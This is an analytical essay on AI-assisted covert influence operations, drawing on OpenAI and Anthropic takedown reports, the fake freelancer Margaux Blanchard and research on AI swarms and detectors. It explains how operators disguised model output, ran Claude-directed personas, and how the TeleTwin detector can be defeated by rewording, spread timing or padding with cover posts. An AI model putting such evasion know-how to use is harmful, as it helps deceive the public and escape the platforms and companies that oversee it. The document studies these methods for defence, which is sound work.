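OpenAI has described three networks that probably originated in China and used ChatGPT to write comments. OpenAI's *Operation "Nine–emdash Line"* (2025) covers posts about the South China Sea, the Philippine president and Hong Kong activists. The name refers to China's "nine-dash line" claim in that sea and the long dashes in the posts.

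Its accounts were easy to recognise because they had stock photographs or default usernames and reused hashtags, images and videos from earlier Chinese operations. The Philippine news site Philstar found some of the accounts independently. In one exchange, an operator attacked Hong Kong activists from one X account and then praised them from another, perhaps to simulate a debate.

Most of the posts got little or no response, and OpenAI rated the operation Category 2. Often the only replies and reposts came from the network's own accounts, which made linked exposure more likely because an investigator could find more of the network by looking at who had replied. On a popular post, those replies would have been mixed in with replies from hundreds of strangers.

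OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes a network that posted comments and cartoons against US trade policy. OpenAI connected it to other X accounts that falsely claimed someone had stolen their ChatGPT data. Those accounts had reposted the network's content, and accounts from both groups had quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. All the accounts that quoted the post were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers.

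One account had also posted images used by Nine–emdash Line, but OpenAI didn't consider this enough to prove a connection. It rated Tech and Tariffs Category 1. Without help from OpenAI, X seems to have suspended the accounts that quoted the post.

OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes operators who posed as Americans who blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. The operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with government clients. They had planned for the risk that one exposed account would expose others, with backup accounts and separate activity for each account so that platforms wouldn't detect the coordination. But they used ChatGPT to edit the reports describing these precautions, which revealed the plan to OpenAI. E&E News' *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes* reports that OpenAI caught the campaign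 because its operators were using ChatGPT.

The sources differ on whether OpenAI rated Data Center Bandwagon. OpenAI's full report on both campaigns, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), rates only Tech and Tariffs. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: 'Likely' Chinese influence operation tried to use ChatGPT to stir debate on data centers* says OpenAI gave the two campaigns "a 1 and 2", which would put Data Center Bandwagon in Category 2. OpenAI found little genuine engagement with either campaign. CyberScoop points out that OpenAI isn't a neutral party because it wants to build data centres in the US, but OpenAI also says the public debate began without Chinese help.

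All three networks seem to have failed mainly because they attracted no attention, and OpenAI exposed them afterwards. Inattention and exposure are hard to separate as causes, though, because a platform that keeps suspending new accounts also keeps them from gaining followers.

### Followers and views

A Russian case shows how much a post's reach depends on the account's followers. In February 2026, OpenAI reported on ChatGPT users linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. One user generated seven posts from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. Their views ranged from 57 to over 150,000.

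The account behind the first post had more than 600,000 followers, and the account behind the second had 827. The first account had roughly 700 times as many followers, and its post got roughly 2,600 times as many views. OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI. Six posts are too few to rule out an effect from differences in writing quality, but they came from one batch, so such differences are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

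A language model can replace a comment in seconds, and an operator loses almost nothing when a new account with no followers is exposed. But an account with 600,000 followers may have taken years to build, and if it can be linked to the disposable accounts, a mistake on one that nobody reads could expose it too and end it. The operator has good reason to keep the large account away from the disposable ones, but then it can't give their posts an audience.

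### China's "cyber special operations"

The largest effort that OpenAI described in February 2026 was a set of covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese government. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked the model to edit reports on these campaigns, which the user called "cyber special operations". According to the reports, 300 operators worked on them in one province, and other provinces had similar teams. The operators used thousands of accounts, and the user listed more than 100 tactics.

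In October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister soon afterwards. ChatGPT refused, but a later status report suggests that the campaign went ahead without its help. According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days. Few people saw the posts that OpenAI could still find. None of the YouTube videos had more than four views, and the most viewed image on the art site Pixiv had 108.

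The campaign's main hashtag, which meant "right-wing symbiont", was in awkward Japanese. In November a more natural version appeared with the same images. The new wording was less suspicious, but it could be linked to the old one because one YouTube channel had posted the same video under both.

One X account also linked the two campaigns. In January 2025 it posted nine replies attacking a Chinese dissident and a human-rights group, and after ten months of silence it posted against Takaichi.

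The unit's overall results were also poor. It reported making more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (less than 0.3%) received over 300 shares or comments. The unit had little reason to understate its success, since it was reporting to its superiors.

Some other tactics didn't require anyone to believe a persona was real. The user claimed that operators had provoked the dissident Hui Bo into arguing on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI couldn't confirm this, but X had restricted Hui's account. The operators also described sending threats and forging documents, and claimed that some dissidents had stopped posting. Harassment can succeed even if the victim knows that every account is fake, so contradictions and signs of AI matter much less than in persuasion.

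### Refusals and leftover prompts

Early AI-run accounts and websites sometimes exposed themselves by publishing a model's refusals or parts of its instructions. In 2023 Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer found a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that apparently used ChatGPT. They searched for "as an AI language model", a phrase common in ChatGPT's refusals that accounts in the network had posted by mistake. In 2024 OpenAI reported that influence operators had posted its models' refusals on social media. The same year, the security company Recorded Future found a Russian-linked network of websites whose articles still contained parts of the operators' instructions to the model.

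A posted refusal is almost impossible to explain away, and anyone can search for its wording to find every account that has posted it. It is therefore far more dangerous to the network than a contradiction between two comments, which a reader has to find by comparing them. But a simple program can prevent it by blocking any draft that contains a refusal phrase.

Newer slips tend to come from attempts to hide the use of AI. Many people associate the long dash with ChatGPT, so some operators delete it from the output or ask the model not to use it. OpenAI found an article on a Ghanaian news website in which someone had removed the dashes without repairing the sentences, leaving garbled text. OpenAI could recognise the article because it had the original, but a reader would probably have blamed a careless editor.

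The operations that Anthropic described in September 2026 took similar precautions. Several operators asked Claude to remove signs of automated writing, and some kept lists of banned words for their AI agents.

### A service that let Claude decide

A model can also choose what each account does. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that ran more than 100 personas on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. Claude wrote their comments and helped keep each persona consistent. It also decided whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a post.

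Accounts that make separate decisions are less likely to reveal themselves by all reposting the same thing at once. Candid.Technology reports that the operator also instructed the personas to respond with humour or sarcasm when someone accused them of being bots.

In the earlier three-factor model, such a joke is an excuse. It is less likely to work in public than in a private chat because it has to satisfy everyone who reads the accusation, not just the person who made it. If 100 accounts deflect accusations in the same style, the jokes could also help someone link the accounts. Anthropic's summary doesn't report how often the jokes worked.

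The service interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of its posts went viral. Anthropic says the operator wanted long-term contact instead, and promoted moderate political views. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout Scale suits operations that seek a large audience but not those that try to build relationships or join a community. A persona that slowly wins the trust of 50 people in a local group could matter to those people and still be in Category 1. But Anthropic doesn't show that this service won anyone's trust, and a like from a fake account also counts as interaction.

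Anthropic discovered the service by monitoring how customers used Claude. The personas could behave differently from one another on X and Facebook, but the same customer was giving Claude instructions for all of them. But banning that customer doesn't remove the personas' accounts on social media. Some of Nine–emdash Line's X accounts, for example, kept posting after OpenAI banned the operators from ChatGPT.

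As with scams, AI companies see only the operations that use their models, and they publish only some of the cases they find. Their reports are therefore weak evidence that most AI-run networks fail, though they are good evidence of how networks get caught.

### Swarms with memory

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026) that the next networks will be harder to recognise. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals with varied wording, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

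They argue that networks of AI agents would be harder to detect, because investigators now find coordination by looking for accounts too similar to be independent. Older networks copied text and posted on fixed schedules. Agents could write in different styles, post at different times and learn which approaches succeed. With memory, each could also join a community and stay for months, so its history would look like a person's.

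Schroeder and colleagues present much of this as a projection. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) similarly concludes that the components are emerging but nobody has yet shown wide use of fully autonomous swarms. Anthropic's 2025 case had several of these components, including persistent personas and some automated decisions, but people still chose the clients and the political aims.

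Shared memory files help AI agents work towards one goal, but they also give the agents common habits that can link them. Anthropic's 2026 report describes operators who promoted an exiled Iranian opposition group, the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran. Their AI agent stored approved sources, banned words and rules for managing accounts in memory files, so it could keep producing content without a person directing each session. The operators didn't share account infrastructure or visibly coordinate, but Anthropic found the same playbook in all their workspaces.

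Varied wording doesn't hide other connections either. In another of Anthropic's cases, a French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news websites and more than 250 X accounts that commented on them. The sites took different political positions for different audiences, but the agency had registered their domains over ten weeks and put them on the same hosting setup. In September 2025, several of the sites published almost identical articles within three minutes. Anthropic rated the operation Category 2, with little engagement from real readers.

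Schroeder and colleagues note that some operators may welcome exposure, because news of fake accounts can make people distrust real ones. An operator who wants to cause confusion could gain from the discovery of all 100 accounts, though the same discovery would ruin a campaign to persuade people about tariffs.

### Testing whether investigators could find them

Researchers rarely know which accounts on a real platform belong to a secret campaign, so they can't easily measure how many a detector misses. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, solved this by adding fictional campaigns to real data. They collected about 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels, mostly in English and Russian, from March to August 2025. Each fictional campaign was a group of 5, 10 or 20 fake channels whose posts came from a language model.

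Each fake channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus either one or four that promoted the campaign's message. The researchers scored detectors on how likely they were to rank a random fake channel as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1.

| What the detector compares | Easy case | Score | Harder case | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
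| Identical text | Copied posts | 1.00 | Reworded posts | 0.36–0.53 |
| Posting times | Within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One campaign post a day | 0.87–0.94 |

A detector that looked for shared links was also perfect until the campaign stopped sharing links. An operator with a language model can therefore defeat the older methods with almost no effort, as Schroeder and colleagues feared. But rewording alone didn't defeat the detector that compared meaning. It found the busier campaigns even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English, because the channels still made the same claims.

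The quieter campaigns were much harder to find than their scores suggest, because real channels far outnumbered fake ones. On average, at most one of the ten channels the detector ranked as most suspicious belonged to the campaign. To catch eight of the ten fake channels in the hardest case, the detector also had to flag 16.6% of the real ones, or about 32, so only a fifth of its warnings would be right.

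### Why quiet campaigns disappear

The way the detector scores channels helps to explain this. For each pair of channels, it calculates

pair score = matching posts ÷ √(posts by one channel × posts by the other)

A channel's total is the sum of its five highest pair scores. The median total among the real channels was 0.14, and a tenth of them scored above 0.44, because news channels often report the same events.

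Suppose each campaign post matches one post from every other fake channel, and the cover posts match nothing. With four campaign posts and ten cover posts a day, a fake channel would score 5 × 4/14, or 1.43, well above nearly all real channels. With one campaign post a day, it would score 5 × 1/11, or 0.45, about the same as the most similar tenth of real channels.

The operator could get the same result by adding cover posts. With four campaign posts and 45 cover posts a day, the score would be only 0.41. A language model can write the extra posts cheaply, so the operator might not need to promote the message less often. Antonakaki and Ioannidis didn't test this many cover posts against real channels, and cover posts about the same news would match each other and raise the score. But the calculation suggests that a detector of this kind is easier to defeat with cover posts than with better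 disguises.

Lowering the detector's threshold to catch quiet campaigns would affect some communities much more than others. In the hardest case, the detector wrongly flagged about 30% of channels offering alternative views on geopolitics, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli channels, though some of these groups were small. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) notes that such methods assume genuine users behave in somewhat distinctive ways. Channels that repeat the same news agencies behave alike even if nobody is coordinating them.

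The fake channels also sometimes posted identical text, a mistake that resembles a leftover prompt. In the campaigns where each channel wrote in its own voice, 3% to 6% of the campaign posts were exact duplicates because the system used the original text when rewriting failed. The detector for identical text still did no better than chance. A person could find the other channels by searching for a duplicated sentence, but would first have to be suspicious enough to search.

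### Other signals, and the limits of simulation

Detectors can also judge accounts individually. *TRACE-Bot* (2026), which analyses both an account's writing and its behaviour, identified AI-driven bots with up to 98.46% accuracy in tests. If 1% of a platform's accounts were bots and the detector had that accuracy on both bots and people, only 39% of the accounts it flagged would be bots. The share could be even lower in practice. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) warns that standard tests often exaggerate performance because they compare bots with randomly chosen users. It recommends comparing bots with real people who post just as often, and testing on later events and other platforms.

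*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) also proposes looking for sudden changes in what an account does. This could catch an account like the one that attacked a Chinese dissident, went silent for ten months and then turned to Japanese politics. It would be less effective against a persona that has steadily promoted one cause from the start.

Schroeder and colleagues suggest testing detectors on simulated swarms. Antonakaki and Ioannidis found a serious problem with this when they repeated their test on a simulated Telegram, where AI agents imitated 100 real channels. The detector that compared meaning had found every busy campaign in the real data, but it scored only 0.57 to 0.61 in the simulation. This was partly because the fake channels posted more cover than before, but mainly because the simulated channels were so alike, with a typical similarity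 score about 40 times that of real channels.

AI agents may coordinate by accident. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites evidence that they can reproduce the patterns of real campaigns without direct human control. On a platform where people write most posts, such coordination would make a swarm of agents easier to find, because the agents would resemble each other more than they resemble other users. If ordinary users also let language models write their posts, this resemblance would no longer distinguish the swarm.

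The simulation also suggests that linked exposure could reach people outside the network. When some of the ordinary agents could see a campaign's posts, 10 to 15 of them repeated its claims in their own words, and the detector flagged many of these agents as members of the campaign. Real people may be harder to influence than simulated agents, but a platform that removed every account resembling those in a successful campaign would also remove some of the people the campaign had persuaded.

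## Fake journalists and a front research centre

A fake account on X has to find its own readers, and most of the networks that OpenAI and Anthropic exposed found very few. An established news outlet already has readers, but a fake journalist usually has to get past an editor to reach them. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI has observed that, of the 30 covert influence operations it has exposed over two and a half years, those that placed material in real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

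An Iranian operation published under seven invented names for more than a year, although editors should be harder to deceive than people on a dating app. Checking what strangers tell them is part of an editor's job, and a fake journalist has to convince them repeatedly to keep publishing. The freelance byline Margaux Blanchard, which has no known connection to the Iranian operation, lasted about four months. A Russian operation had to convince a different kind of professional, the researchers it employed.

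### Seven bylines and nearly 100 articles

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) calls the Iranian operation "Bogus Bylines". Its operators invented seven Western journalists and pitched long articles, mainly about the conflict between the US and Iran, to small and medium-sized online outlets. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI found nearly 100 articles, including republished copies, in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) adds that the articles became more frequent after the US-Iran war began.

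Some articles didn't have to convince an editor. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) points out that one persona posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive US news site, where anyone can publish without review. Sites that republished an article may not have checked it again either. The clearest success was at the Middle East Monitor, a British site that published at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors, according to NBC News.

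The operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles, prepare pitches to editors and draft internal reports. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI made the writing seem authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thinks an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to get such articles published a few years ago. As in the scam compounds, AI probably removed more signs of deception than it added.

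The operation also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies. On the six-level Breakout Scale, OpenAI put the comments in Category 2 and the articles in Category 4. The same operators used ChatGPT for both, so the outlets' existing readers probably explain much of the difference. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, though that number doesn't measure how many people read the fake authors' work.

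### The town that nobody could find

In early August 2025, Jacob Furedi, the editor of Dispatch, a new publication for long-form reporting, received a pitch from Margaux Blanchard for a story about Gravemont, a former mining town in Colorado that had supposedly become a secretive training ground for death investigators. Tobitt (2025) describes the exchange in *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles*, written for Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists. Furedi thought at once that ChatGPT had written the pitch, although it was otherwise perfect for Dispatch. He normally ignores such pitches, but this time he replied that he could find nothing about Gravemont online and asked how Blanchard had heard of it.

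Blanchard replied that Gravemont "doesn't advertise itself" and claimed to have pieced the story together from public records requests, former trainees and a former miner. This explained why a search would find nothing, and Furedi admitted that it could seem very convincing. But he then asked to see the records requests. Blanchard ignored that question and answered the ones about the fee and the length of the trip.

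In the seven-day experiment, the persona only had to apologise for forgetting the name, because the participant couldn't check whether it was really forgetful. But Furedi asked for something that would exist outside the conversation if the story were true. Blanchard could have forged a records request, but Furedi could then have called the office that had supposedly received it.

On 15 August Furedi accused Blanchard of publishing fabricated stories and got no answer. He also alerted Press Gazette, which found that at least six outlets had published Blanchard's work since April. Most of the articles quoted named people whom Press Gazette couldn't trace. One was described as a 28-year-old Disneyland enthusiast with more than 100,000 followers, but the first search result for her name was a woman with 230 followers.

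Business Insider took down two personal essays two and a half hours after Press Gazette raised its doubts on 19 August. Cone Magazine removed an article about streetwear within hours. Index on Censorship, SFGate and Naked Politics later withdrew articles too. Index, which campaigns for free expression, said it had become a victim of the kind of AI impersonation it had long warned about.

Each article that Blanchard published made the next editor less likely to check, but also gave investigators another article to find. Blanchard used earlier bylines to impress new editors, and had sent Furedi the SFGate article as a sample. Those credentials helped Press Gazette find the articles. An editor called Mike commented under Press Gazette's story that he had rejected Blanchard after noticing another surname inside a scholarly paper Blanchard claimed to have written. He said that bylines in well-known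 publications might have fooled him.

### What Wired didn't tell anyone

Wired had discovered the fabrication about three months before Furedi did. In May it published Blanchard's feature about couples who held their weddings in online games, and Mashable and Fast Company followed up the story. According to Wired, which Tobitt quotes in *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’*, Blanchard responded promptly and pleasantly to the editor's notes, and nothing seemed wrong until after publication. Then Blanchard couldn't supply the details that Wired's payment system required, and insisted on PayPal or a cheque.

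Wired became suspicious because of the payment form, not while editing the article. An editor ran the article through two AI detectors, and both rated it as probably human. Wired became sure that it was an AI fabrication only after examining the details more closely and exchanging further messages with Blanchard. The magazine admitted that the article had not received a proper fact-check or the senior edit that new contributors should normally get.

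Two weeks after publication, Wired replaced the article with a note that it didn't meet the magazine's editorial standards, without mentioning AI or invented sources. The other outlets left their articles up, and Blanchard was still pitching in August. After a reporter learned of Furedi's discovery, five more outlets withdrew articles, most of them within days. All the articles carried the same name, but whether one discovery exposed the rest depended less on the mistake than on whether the person who found it told others.

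Several other editors had also seen through Blanchard. One, at a long-form magazine, noticed that Blanchard's answers repeated phrases from the editor's own emails. The editor turned the pitch down and made up a person as an example of the kind of subject the magazine wanted. Blanchard replied with a plan to interview that person. Language models sometimes accept a false suggestion in this way, though a careless human fraudster might have done the same.

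Sophia Epstein, a former editor at the technology publication Digital Frontier, had also rejected Blanchard. At least four editors, including Epstein, Furedi and Mike, turned Blanchard down, while six outlets published Blanchard's work. The true share of refusals was probably higher, because an editor who ignored an email had little reason to mention it later. But each of these errors ended only one conversation, and Blanchard could write to another editor the same day.

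### Why the Iranian bylines lasted longer

The Iranian operation lasted at least 15 months, though some of the seven names may have been used for only part of that time. Its subject probably helped it last. Furedi argued that Blanchard might have got away with an opinion piece for a political website, but that nobody can fake reporting that requires going to a place and speaking to people. A writer can comment on a war by drawing on well-known events. If most of the Iranian articles were commentary, an editor who searched for their main facts would have been able to confirm them, and the search would not have revealed a slanted interpretation.

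The operators also had to convince fewer new editors per article. Blanchard's seven known articles appeared in six outlets, so almost every one needed a new editor's approval. The Middle East Monitor published three times as many articles by only four fake authors. Once an editor has published someone without trouble, they are likely to scrutinize that person's next article less.

If each approach to a new editor had a 10% chance of leading to public exposure, and later articles for the same editor carried no risk, Blanchard's ten known approaches would together have a 65% chance of leading to exposure. The four bylines at the Middle East Monitor would together have a 34% chance, however many articles they went on to publish. The 10% is invented, and later articles do carry some risk, but regular contributors face fewer checks than writers who keep approaching new outlets.

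Money may have mattered too. Blanchard may have wanted only the fees, and collecting them required payment details that didn't fit the persona. OpenAI thinks a commercial company may have run the Iranian operation for a client. Such a company could offer articles for free and avoid the request for payment details that caught Blanchard at Wired, although it isn't known whether the seven authors asked for payment.

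Using several names also limited the damage if someone doubted one of them. A search for one fake author would not have turned up the other six, whereas a search for Blanchard turned up everything. An editor at the Middle East Monitor could have compared four of the authors, but there is no public sign that anyone did, or that the outlets discussed their contributors with each other.

At least one of the fake journalists had a visible flaw in his social media accounts. Ervin B. Hoskins called himself an American freelance writer, but Instagram's account information showed that he was based in Iran, and X's showed that he had connected through an Android app in West Asia. An American who writes about the Middle East might live in West Asia, but an account based in Iran would at least have given an editor reason to ask about it. An editor could have found this information even if the articles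 were perfectly consistent. The Straits Times mentions the location data because OpenAI supplied screenshots of it, not because an editor had noticed it.

### Real researchers with an invented employer

The Russian operation in the same report, "Dark Clark", aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in several Latin American countries, but also to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. Its operators used a persona called Mia Clark to run the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and the region's relations with India. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that "Clark" hired local researchers, paid their salaries and directed their work.

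OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the centre and concluded that its staff had produced most of the content themselves, apparently without knowing they worked for Russians. It called the centre the most complex front identity it had disrupted. The idea is older than language models, and OpenAI compared the centre to a 2020 Russian operation that posed as an independent news outlet.

Using real employees greatly reduces the number of false claims that a persona has to keep consistent. If Mia Clark had written 60 articles and made one claim about her own life in each, 1,770 pairs of claims could have conflicted. Real researchers can give their true names, degrees and past jobs, and can answer callers' questions about interviews they did. Clark only had to be believable as an employer. If she told her staff ten things about herself, only 45 pairs could conflict.

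The employees were also a risk, because they dealt with Clark directly. Any of them might have wondered where the money came from or why nobody had met her, and exposed the whole centre. But people paid a salary for ordinary work have little reason to investigate their employer, and much of this work was genuine research. The operators gave their most visible work to people who had nothing to hide, unlike romance-baiting gangs, which give the riskiest stage to trusted specialists.

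*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), which OpenAI had published six weeks earlier, describes a front without such employees, the International Burke Institute. The institute called itself an expert community based in Israel and claimed links to Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. OpenAI checked 36 articles from the institute's expert profiles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*. The site credited one of the copies to a professor who hadn't written it.

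Readers could have caught these errors by pasting a sentence into a search engine, and the professor could have complained. Fortune (2026) reports another giveaway, an English article that used "svetofor", the word for "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages. OpenAI's models hadn't generated the website's content, so AI didn't cause the copying. Dark Clark avoided such errors by paying people to do original work.

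### How Dark Clark reached Category 5

OpenAI rated Dark Clark Category 5, its highest rating for any operation it has disrupted. The main reason was a hoax in Peru. The operators claimed that in May 2026 they had emailed schools from an address that seemed to belong to Lima's regional education authority. They told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews.

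The Peruvian outlet Extra reported that one school did hold such an event. A Polish news report about it then led a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country. That response put the operation in Category 5.

A journalist who checked would have found that the event had happened. The operators had lied about who requested it, and the school was best placed to catch that lie by calling the education authority. The operators had to deceive the school only briefly, and then they had a true story to spread. As with the research centre, real people supplied the part that outsiders were most likely to check.

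The rating reflects the furthest point the operation reached, which was in Poland rather than Latin America. The operators' reports are poor evidence of their success elsewhere, because OpenAI found that they took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Their claim about the school hoax is more credible than most of the others, because OpenAI confirmed that matching stories had appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press.

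Some of the operation's other fakes did attract suspicion. The operators used ChatGPT to create supposedly leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and Antoniuk reports that some of the false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. A denial can discredit a forged document without revealing who forged it, and there is no report that any of these checks led to Mia Clark or the centre. The operators could replace a discredited document and continue the operation.

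### Exposure through ChatGPT

News coverage doesn't explain how OpenAI first noticed the Russian or Iranian accounts, and it doesn't credit any editor, reader or employee with exposing either operation. The errors that outsiders could see, such as Hoskins's location and the forged documents, therefore don't seem to have helped expose the operations, although one of them could have prompted a private tip. Most of what became public about the operations came from the operators' use of ChatGPT.

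Dark Clark's operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unidentified superior. In most cases, OpenAI didn't see them use it to create campaign content. The centre's staff were already writing its articles, but the operators still had to report on their own work. Linvill says they were looking for a shortcut, as many office workers do, and that the shortcut helped get them caught.

The operators may also have used other companies' models. Lautman cites a separate investigation that found that Politology, a Russian influence network, was paying for both ChatGPT and Claude. Dark Clark's operators had claimed credit for activities linked to Politology, but OpenAI couldn't establish that the same organisation ran Dark Clark and Politology.

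The table separates the work of AI from the work of people as far as the evidence allows.

| | Bogus Bylines | Dark Clark | Margaux Blanchard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published articles | ChatGPT polished them | Local researchers wrote most of them | A language model probably wrote them |
| Contact with editors or staff | ChatGPT helped with pitches | Operators posed as Mia Clark | A language model probably helped |
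| Forged documents | None reported | ChatGPT helped to create them | Blanchard put a false name on scholarly papers |
| Internal reports | ChatGPT drafted them | ChatGPT's main task | None known |

AI isn't known to have run any of the three on its own. The evidence is weakest for Blanchard, because no AI company has published records of the conversations. According to MediaPost's *'Wired' And 'Business Insider' Take Down AI-Generated Articles*, it was still unclear after the retractions whether Blanchard was a real person.

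As with the service that ran its personas through Claude, the company behind the model could see what outsiders couldn't. An editor saw polished English from an American freelancer, while OpenAI could see that someone was writing to ChatGPT mainly in Persian and preparing pitches for several such freelancers. Both groups used VPNs to hide their location, but OpenAI could still see what they asked for. The internal reports revealed even more, as they had in the Chinese campaigns. A mistake in one would not have alerted any target, but OpenAI could detect the operation even from a flawless report.

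This kind of exposure can still come late. The first Iranian article appeared 15 months before OpenAI announced the bans, although it isn't known when the operators began to use ChatGPT. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* argues that AI companies should report regularly on such operations, because they can see activity that social media platforms and governments may miss. Regular reports would also let other companies act on what one has found, just as Press Gazette's story allowed the outlets that had published Blanchard to act.

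The Middle East Monitor took down the fake authors' pages after the operation became public. Daily Kos prohibits pretending to be someone else, but the persona's posts were still online there when NPR published its story.
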